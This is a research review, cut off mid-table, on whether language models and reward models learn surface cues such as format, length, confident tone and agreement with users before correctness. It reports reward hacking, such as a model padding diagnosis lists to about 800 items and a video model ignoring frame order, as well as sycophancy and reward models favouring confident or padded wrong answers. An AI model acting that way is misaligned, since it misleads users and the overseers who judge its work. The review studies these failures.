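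These are mostly preference ratings, the same kind of evidence that made the ChatGPT imitations look better than they were. The choice of training examples may also have raised the ratings. About 40% came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and Zhou and colleagues dropped any answer from there that was shorter than 1,200 characters or written in the first person. When they trained one smaller model on filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on unfiltered ones, ChatGPT graded the first model's responses half a point higher on a six-point scale. They attribute this to quality, but several of the filters concern style. The ratings are good evidence that a model can learn a popular style from 1,000 examples, but weaker evidence that more examples would not improve its knowledge or reasoning.

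*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) offers further support for the hypothesis. It compares the next-token predictions of base models with those of their fine-tuned versions, and finds that the two agree on the most likely token at most positions. It also finds that a fixed prompt with a few examples can make a base model behave much more like a fine-tuned one, without changing any weights. The prompting result is strong evidence that base models already have much of the ability. Agreement on most tokens is weaker evidence, because a few tokens can decide whether an answer is right. For example, two models could write the same solution to an arithmetic problem except for the final number.

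There is also evidence that fine-tuning affects more than style. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on facts that PaLM 2 always got right and another on facts that PaLM 2 got right only some of the time. The format was the same, but on test facts of the second kind, the first model scored 60.1% and the second 69.9%. The choice of facts changed how well the model could use what it had learned in pretraining.

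Later studies found bigger changes in mathematics. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on identical data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. On 500 maths problems, the smaller model's score rose from 26.0% to 68.4% with supervised fine-tuning and to 77.0% with reinforcement learning. Some of this gain could still come from format, if the original model often found the answer but didn't present it in a way the grader could read.

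Shi and colleagues also tracked the models' internal features during training. Fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, which then changed little, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout. They did not separate style features from content features, so this comparison of training methods doesn't show which kind settled first.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters rely on three separate findings: a model can adapt from a few examples, by changing a few of its weights, or through a prompt alone. It argues that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to settle the matter, and offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest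 program that performs a task. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed only that superficial methods work to some degree, and tries to measure how much of the change from alignment is superficial.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the hypothesis. Fine-tuning relies heavily on what the model learned in pretraining and can teach a consistent style with few examples, but the choice of examples can also change how often the model is right. Even the strong version would not establish whether a model learns style before correctness within a single run, because if the model already knew everything it needed, fine-tuning could bring out correct answers as quickly as the new style.

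### Rewards for format and for correct answers

To find out whether style changes before correctness, we need to measure both during the same training run. We can do this in reinforcement learning when a program checks the answers, although responses can grow longer during this kind of training too, as they often do with a learned reward.

In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to turn word problems into computer code. In one example, the model has to find the smallest number of carts that can carry 80 golfers, if a golf cart holds four people, a pull cart holds one and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The model has to write its reasoning and then a program, each between a pair of tags. A separate system runs the program and compares the result with the known answer,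 29.

The format reward gives 0.125 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, plus 0.5 if everything is in the right order. The answer reward is 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. A program that allows fractions of a cart gives 28.57, so it could earn the full format reward and nothing for its answer. During training, the format reward rose quickly and levelled off, while the answer reward kept rising gradually. Average accuracy on five benchmarks increased from 42.3% to 60.5%. (The benchmarks accept errors of up to 5%, so they would count 28.57 as correct.)

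Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, saw a similar pattern when they trained models to answer medical questions. Their reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to correct tags around the reasoning. For most models, the total reward started low, increased sharply and then rose gradually. They attribute the sharp increase to format, but they plot only the total, so this is weaker evidence than the separate curves from Guan and colleagues.

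The format was much easier to learn than the task, so this result doesn't establish that models are biased toward learning surface features first. The prompt stated the format explicitly, and one rule covered every problem, whereas each word problem needed its own set of equations. Guan and colleagues also gave partial credit for format but none for a partly correct answer.

Their training method makes this difference matter more. It samples eight responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. If half of a model's responses have the correct format, 99% of groups will contain both successes and failures. If only one response in twenty has the right answer, 34% of groups will, and if one in a hundred does, only 8% will. The model already solved many benchmark problems before training,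 so correct answers were not rare overall. But there may still have been problems it almost never solved, and on those it would seldom get any useful signal about correctness.

The reward's design also partly explains why formatting improved before correctness. If the tags were wrong, the system didn't run the program and gave no credit for the answer. The share of responses scored as correct could therefore never exceed the share with usable formatting, however good the model was at mathematics.

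A fairer test would swap the difficulty of format and correctness, as *Learning from Failure* did with digits and colours. For example, the task could be to add two single-digit numbers in a response whose lines begin with the letters of a given word. The format reward probably wouldn't level off first in that case. If the answer reward did, difficulty would explain why format is usually learned first. Neither study included such a test.

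Learning the format early also seems to have done little harm. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed the format reward, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 39.6%, compared with 39.3% when they included it. We would expect this with the method that Guan and colleagues used. Once all eight responses have the correct format, the format reward raises the group's average by the same amount as each score, so it no longer favours any response and the remaining differences come from the answers. In gradient starvation, by contrast, a cue that fits all the training data leaves little gradient for anything else.

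Even when answers can be checked, a model can earn more reward for correctness without getting better at finding the right answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained models to give a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with full reward if the right answer appeared anywhere in the list. During training, one small model's lists grew from an average of about three items to about 800, and its measured accuracy rose from 38.7% to 59.8%. In another run, they reduced the reward for each additional item. The lists shrank to an average of 1.35 items, and accuracy was only 26.7%.

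### A shortcut that forms later

Some shortcuts become stronger only after training has begun. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both video and text, to answer questions about videos. Correctness made up 90% of the reward and format the other 10%. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames of held-out videos and recorded how often the model's answer to a five-way multiple-choice question stayed the same. A model that relied on the order should often change its answer.

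For about the first 16 steps, the share of unchanged answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. It then rose to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen steps and levelled off. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. If the shortcut had been the first thing the model learned from the reward, the share should have started rising immediately.

The early level was low only compared with the later plateau. A model answering at random would keep the same answer on the shuffled videos about 20% of the time, so Xu's model was already ignoring the order of events in many cases before the rise. The rise also came early in a run of 500 steps. Xu reports accuracy only for the plateau, so although the results are evidence against the model learning the shortcut first, they don't show whether it improved at the task before it came to rely more on the shortcut.

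One general reason for a delay is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In the simplest case, a model chooses between two strategies, one of which earns Δ more reward on average. The probability p that it chooses the higher-reward strategy grows at a rate proportional to Δ × p² × (1 − p)². Growth is about 640 times slower at p = 1% than at p = 50%, so even a shortcut that earns much more reward can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. This could apply to the 800-item lists, which a model would rarely write before training. It is a less convincing explanation for the video model, which already gave the same answer to most shuffled videos at the start.

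Xu also tried a penalty for correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling. The penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers to 0.60 when applied for 50 steps from a checkpoint before the rise, but left it between 0.78 and 0.88 when applied after the rise. When training included the penalty from the start, the shortcut grew to 0.89 and later fell to 0.67.

Accuracy also fell, from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 with it. Xu interprets the fall as a sign that the shortcut had inflated accuracy. But the penalty may have caused some of the fall directly. At this strength, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns a total reward of 0, while a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1. On questions that a viewer can answer from the frames in any order, the model therefore earns more reward for a wrong answer in the correct format than for a correct one.

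## Length in reward models

Length is the easiest surface cue to measure in a reward model, and Singhal and colleagues studied it in the most detail. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and then used those reward models to train policies.

WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, labelled by human raters. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat responses from a language model, labelled according to the prompts used to generate them. For example, the model might get an extra instruction to be unhelpful when it writes the rejected response.

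### A weak cue with a strong influence

Always choosing the longer response works only a little better than guessing on these datasets. Singhal and colleagues measured how closely the trained reward models' scores followed length by sampling eight responses to each prompt and correlating score with length within each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
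| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that length can account for about half of the variation in scores among responses to the same prompt. The correlation can be this high even though length is right only 55.7% of the time, because the correlation depends on how much length matters compared with everything else the model uses. If the model has learned little else, even a small weight on length produces a high correlation.

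The labels would also justify some correlation between length and a model's scores. Suppose a model combines length with other, independent evidence about which response the rater chose, weights both optimally, and reaches the accuracy in the table. If the other evidence is normally distributed, the model's scores would correlate with length at about 0.4 in each dataset. The measured correlations are all higher, especially on WebGPT and RLCD, which suggests that these models rely on length more than the labels justify. The comparison is rough because the sampled responses may vary in length more or less than the training pairs.

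Whether a reward model favours long or short responses depends on its training data, so the bias isn't simply a preference for length that the model starts with. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because refusals are often both short and harmless. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong positive correlation in a model trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

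### Which pairs the model ranks confidently

To find out where the reliance on length came from, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs and tracked the margin of every training pair. They averaged each margin over epochs two to five, grouped the pairs by this average, and calculated how often the longer response was the chosen one in each group.

Most pairs had an average margin near zero, so the model had learned little about them. Among the rest, the margin closely followed length. The chosen response was usually the longer one when the model confidently agreed with the label, and nearly always the shorter one when it confidently disagreed. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

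The confident mistakes are striking because the model was trained on these pairs. Badly misranked pairs have the largest gradients, so every epoch pushed the model to correct them. They presumably stayed misranked because opposing gradients from the other pairs outweighed theirs. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble learning clear features from most of the data and depend on a small set of easy pairs whose rankings length explains.

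This is good evidence that pairs consistent with the length heuristic are easy to fit, but it doesn't show that the model learns length first. The analysis leaves out the first epoch, and the reward models that Singhal and colleagues used to train policies needed only one or two epochs, so the measurements begin roughly when reward-model training normally ends.

Averaging also hides the order of learning in later epochs. A pair with margins of −2, −1, 1 and 2 has the same average as one with margins of 2, 1, −1 and −2, although the model is learning to rank the first pair correctly and getting worse at ranking the second. The two pairs have the same variance too, so they appear at the same point in the plots of average against variance that Singhal and colleagues also provide.

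### Balancing the data

If reward models rely on length because chosen responses are usually longer, removing that imbalance should reduce the reliance. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until a chosen response was as likely to be, say, 20 tokens longer than the rejected one as 20 tokens shorter.

They also tried adding mismatched pairs to the original data. In each pair, the "chosen" response had lost its original comparison but answered the question, while the "rejected" response had won its comparison but answered a different question. The table gives each model's accuracy, then the correlation between its scores and length.

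| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Original plus mismatched pairs | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the positive correlation between length and reward but left the model barely better than guessing, so it learned almost nothing useful from these labels without length. On Stack, the balanced model lost accuracy but stayed well above chance, so it must have learned features other than length.

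The RLCD result is harder to explain because the model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the label in the balanced data. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length bias may be harder to remove for RLCD. The model may also be rewarding something that tends to make responses longer, such as specific detail. In that case, the correlation would overstate how much the model uses length itself.

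Adding mismatched pairs reduced the correlation in all three datasets without lowering accuracy. This may be because many of these pairs work like conflict pairs. Responses that won their original comparisons tend to be longer, so the response to the wrong question is often the longer one, even though it is always less relevant. However, a model can learn to reject an answer to a different question without learning to recognise a factual error.

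### What policies learned from the rewards

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with reinforcement learning and measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer responses. They grouped responses by length into 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each range before and after training. Because responses in the same range have similar lengths, the researchers counted any increase within a range as gain from other features.

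The next table also gives each policy's win rate against the fine-tuned model it started from, as judged by a set of OpenAI models. For comparison, Singhal and colleagues trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. They also tried picking the longest of eight responses from the fine-tuned model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
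| Average tokens after training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is imprecise because responses became so much longer that few groups contained many responses from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. In that run, 15% of the reward gain was not due to length, so most of the gain still came from longer responses. On Stack, responses were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

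The length-only reward was

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a response of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens gets 1, regardless of content. Policies trained on this length-based reward did about as well as those trained with reward models, so by this measure the reward models added almost nothing to it.

But length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must have changed something else about the responses.

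Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from its starting point, so adding description may be the way to write more with the smallest penalty. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. This explanation is plausible, but the judges' own length biases could also have affected these win rates.

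Longer answers can turn out very differently. When asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the original WebGPT policy chose paper and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then added several sentences of partly wrong explanation. In a Stack example, the question was how to detect an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system. The original policy replied with a few links, while the trained one gave detailed instructions for Android.

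### Length under DPO

Policies also write longer responses after DPO. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. DPO's implicit reward identified the preferred response 57% of the time on WebGPT and 62% on Stack, only slightly better than always choosing the longer one. On RLCD it was right 78% of the time, compared with 63.1% for choosing the longer one.

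These results are from the end of training. The best evidence on timing is still the early peak in win rates that Park, Rafailov and colleagues found, but it doesn't isolate correctness.

Even a measure of how well the model fits preferences can mislead when surface cues predict the labels. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to build DPO data, in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response. If the two models use a surface feature at rates p and q, and write their responses independently, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

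½ + ½ × |p − q|.

For instance, if the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a reward model can identify the chosen response 70% of the time from bullet points alone. More data from the same two models won't weaken this cue.

In the original dataset, which used many models and an automatic judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. When Curci and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with two models from the Qwen3 family, the share rose to 82%.

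Across the pairs of models that Curci and colleagues tried, the trained policies ranked the chosen response higher about 27 percentage points more often than policies trained on the original data, but did worse on benchmarks of maths, coding and other skills. The researchers think the policies were exploiting surface differences between the two writers, but they didn't test this by changing those differences one at a time.

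Length can't be the whole explanation, because data from two OLMo 2 models produced poor results even though the models' responses were similar in length. On maths problems, a simple classifier given only a response's formatting could often identify which of two models had written it. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each response's reward by its length, which should weaken the length shortcut.

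A fast rise in DPO's training accuracy isn't evidence that the policy is learning correctness, because the rise might come entirely from pairs where a surface cue agrees with the label.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit pairs that contradict a surface cue by memorising them. To measure this, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 of these models and held out from the other five. They define a pair's counterfactual memorization as

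average probability of the user's choice from models trained on the pair − the same average from models not trained on it.

Suppose a user prefers a one-word answer to a paragraph. If models trained on this pair give the user's choice a probability of 0.9 and models not trained on it give 0.3, the pair's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.6. For a pair in which the user prefers the paragraph, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.85. The difference is only 0.1 because models can already predict the user's choice from what they learned from other pairs.

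Verhoeven and colleagues used a small Llama model with about 1 billion weights and two datasets of conversations. PRISM has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all with responses from the same model. The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how features of the pairs, such as differences in length, affected the reward models' performance.

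Length and complexity affected the reward models' performance much more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. On the regression's scale, these features had an average effect of 0.36 on held-out pairs and 0.15 on training pairs in PRISM, and 0.20 and 0.10 in Community Alignment. In PRISM, the pairs that models ranked correctly only after training on them often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models had apparently learned a general preference for longer, more complex responses and memorised many of the exceptions.

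This resembles the experiments with random labels, in which networks learned the general pattern before they memorised the errors. It is unclear whether the reward models likewise learned length before the exceptions, because Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation only after three epochs, when accuracy on held-out data had already passed its peak. The training loss also dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which suggests that one pass was enough for the models to memorise something about individual pairs. The two kinds of learning may have overlapped from early on.

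The results also differ from those of Singhal and colleagues, whose models still confidently misranked some training pairs after several epochs. The two studies used different models, data and training settings, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models mostly memorised pairs in which users strongly preferred one response, rather than close calls. They call this a misallocation of capacity, because an ideal reward model would learn a general rule for the easy pairs and memorise the difficult ones. Their explanation is that training can safely widen the score gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

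That explanation has two weaknesses. Such pairs contribute little to the gradient, so training should do little to widen their margins. And the strength of a user's preference barely predicted performance on held-out PRISM pairs, so pairs that were easy for people weren't necessarily easy for the model. The PRISM training loss also took preference strength into account, which may have contributed to the pattern. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, which had no direct ratings of preference strength, so Verhoeven and colleagues estimated it from different users' choices.

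These results are correlational, and the estimates are noisy because they use five held-out models per pair. A smaller set of runs with a model three times the size produced similar results. However, the labels in both datasets are users' preferences, so a memorised exception could be a user's correct choice of a short answer or a user's mistake.

### When longer answers are better

A reward model that favours length may have learned a real human preference. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* acknowledges that people often prefer detailed summaries and thorough explanations, and that users sometimes ask for long responses. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier attempts to remove length bias ignored length's legitimate influence on preferences and so made reward models less accurate.

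A length bias can therefore look excessive when it only reflects the labels. The uncorrected 7-billion-weight reward model in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* was right on 80.1% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and on 58.7% when the rejected one was longer. This gap of 21 percentage points seems like clear evidence that the model relied too much on length.

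However, the chosen response was longer in 59% of the test pairs that differed in length, so a model that predicts these raters well should make some use of length. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, an ideal model with the same overall accuracy would be right on about 81% of pairs when the chosen response was longer and 57% when it was shorter. The actual gap is slightly smaller, so this model apparently relied on length no more than the labels justified, unlike the ones that Singhal and colleagues trained.

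How reward changes with length also gives some support to this defence. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend beyond that. We would expect roughly this pattern if extra words usually add useful information at first and then add less and less. But the reward model may also have been trained on too few very long responses to learn a consistent preference about them.

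The calculation doesn't show that longer answers are more likely to be correct, because it takes the raters' choices as given, and raters may favour long wrong answers. To test whether a model rewards length or the information that comes with it, we need responses that differ in length but contain the same information, such as the padded maths answers in *One Bias After Another*. *One Bias After Another* also finds that reward still rises with length in recent reward models, including some trained to avoid length bias, with rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 on a public benchmark. These correlations alone don't show whether the models are rewarding padding or useful detail.

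### No checkpoint-by-checkpoint test

A short literature search found no study that tracks both a reward model's use of length and its recognition of correct answers across training checkpoints. Among the closest studies, Singhal and colleagues tracked training pairs, but only from the second epoch, and used raters' choices rather than correctness as labels. Christian and colleagues tested reward models throughout training, but for values such as love and freedom. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* plots curves over successive training steps, but for a small separate network that learns to predict the finished reward model's scores from length.

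The training would take little compute, since Singhal and colleagues trained a WebGPT reward model for one epoch in about an hour on two graphics processors. Researchers could repeat such a run and save checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, to cover the earliest stages closely without storing thousands of copies of the model.

Choosing the data would be harder. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate response pairs designed to separate content quality from length, and these could be a starting point for the held-out pairs. The model would also have to be able to learn correctness from the training data. That might not be possible with WebGPT, since the model trained on its balanced pairs was right only 52.6% of the time.

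## Tone and expressed confidence in raters and reward models

Tone is harder to measure than length. Confident answers also often come from better-informed sources. A reward model that favours confident or agreeable responses may reproduce its raters' preference, or it may amplify a weak pattern in their choices.

### What raters miss in a confident answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in some cases and cautiously and uncertainly in others. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up online, then marked whether each response had a factual error. The researchers checked a sample of about 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

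| Hidden instruction | Responses with an error, crowd workers | Responses with an error, researchers | Share of errors that workers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the second divided by the third, assuming every error the workers marked was real. If some weren't, the workers caught even fewer errors.

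The researchers had only about 60 responses for each instruction, so their error rates could easily be off by ten percentage points. They also acknowledge that their own judgements aren't strictly unbiased. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. But even equal true error rates wouldn't explain why the workers marked three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones.

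A separate group rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5, by any criteria they liked. In a first round of 900 responses without the tone instructions, refusing to answer lowered these ratings the most, while factual errors had much less effect. When the responses later varied in tone, quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, though either could have influenced the other. Workers' general impressions also seem to have affected the error marks, because they marked more factual errors in responses to the wrong prompt, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

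A reward model trained on such judgements would be exposed to a systematic error that is easy to learn because it follows a cue in the text.

### Hedging in the labels and in the reward model

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in four existing preference datasets by searching for phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", or weaken it, such as "I think it's". Weakening phrases appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones, so raters chose hedged responses about 47% of the time. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters apparently disliked hedging a little but did not prefer emphatic confidence.

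Even this small penalty might be reasonable, because the hedged answers may have been worse. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, answers with weakening phrases were right 32% of the time and those with strengthening phrases 53%. It's unclear from the counts whether raters were responding to the hedging itself or to worse answers, because nobody checked which responses in the datasets were correct.

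A reward model trained on these datasets seemed to penalise hedging far more than the labels did, where the bias was a few percentage points. Zhou and colleagues had the model score short replies, written in different tones, to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means a 99.7% probability of preferring the plain one.

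That comparison exaggerates the difference, though. *One Bias After Another* tested the same reward model, a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, on complete sentences. Each question had a direct version ("The answer is ...") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). On questions the model could already answer, it scored the direct version higher in 64% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. On questions it got wrong, the range was 49% to 61%. These figures still suggest a larger penalty for hedging than the labels show, but they are far below 99.7%, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on the wording of the test.

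### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need correcting. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human preferences reward it. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice:

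P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature matters when the others stay the same. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights trained on the same data. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

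Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response supported it, in three human preference datasets.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
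| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

With ties excluded, always choosing the more agreeable response would be right 59% of the time on the first two datasets and 52% on the third. Agreement is therefore about as weak a cue as length was in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used. The HH-RLHF results also fit the modest effects that Sharma and colleagues found in that dataset.

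The preference for agreement depended on whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses to their own prompts, the margin was smaller for valid factual claims (14.2 points) than for invalid moral or interpersonal ones (23.4 points). In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable response to an invalid moral claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices can still learn a broader link between agreement and reward.

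Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. When they gave the same reward model an added dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers, the responses it picked were more truthful.

The reward model's weights were identical in both tests, so it must already have been able to recognise some of the more truthful responses. By default, it relied too much on other features. This partly explains its failures, so they don't show that it had yet to learn to recognise correctness.

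### Changing one feature at a time

To compare people and reward models fairly, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in one surface cue and little else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For jargon, they had GPT-4o answer a question and then rewrite its answer with more technical terms. They then had it rewrite the technical version to remove the jargon, and compared the two rewrites. They didn't compare the technical version with the original answer because rewriting also changes other things, such as polish and word order. GPT-4o has revised both of the texts they compared, so its general habits should affect them in similar ways.

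Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs of responses for each cue. Three people judged every pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The skew is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the cue. People and models can have the same skew even if they disagree about individual pairs, so the researchers also measured how often the model contradicted the human majority, which they call miscalibration.

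On average, four open reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly smaller than people's. Three chatbots that served as judges chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

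Despite the match on sycophancy, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 40.6% of those pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen by coin toss. For jargon, disagreement was above 50%, about what we would expect if the models and people had chosen independently. These estimates come from fewer than 100 pairs per cue after ties are removed, so the human figure of 33.7% for length has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

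Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one response had a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, that one was chosen 54.4% of the time. They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data.

For jargon, however, the models' 47.5% is lower than the 54.4% in the training labels. The models look biased only when compared with people who saw jargon in isolation and mostly rejected it. In ordinary pairs, a technical answer may also be better informed, so raters can choose it despite the jargon. A model that can't distinguish jargon from better information will reward jargon without exaggerating any pattern in the labels.

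Length and vagueness are better candidates for amplification. Both correlated with the raters' choices about as strongly in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. People disliked both in the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models favoured them. The extra preference might come from the base model, from training examples outside the sample, or from these cues being easier to use than the features that raters cared about. The experiment tested only finished models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

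### Biases that follow one direction

In 2024, Leng and colleagues found that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. According to *One Bias After Another*, a later paper, they added a confidence rating between 0 and 10 to each response. *One Bias After Another* repeated the test on five reward models with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". A good reward model would score a correct answer highest when it is labeled "high" and a wrong answer highest when it is labeled "low".

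To measure this, the paper correlated the label each model preferred with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. The correlations ranged from 0.35 for the best model to 0.001 for DeBERTa, so even the best reward model linked confidence to correctness only loosely. A correlation near zero doesn't by itself show that a model prefers confidence, since a model that chose labels at random would also have a correlation near zero.

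The hedging test is more direct. By the paper's standard, a good reward model ranks a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. The table shows the models' average departure from this ranking across four sets of questions, and results for padded maths solutions and for cases where the user suggests a wrong answer. The maths columns show how often each model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one.

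| Reward model | Maths, concise correct solution | Maths, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
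| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

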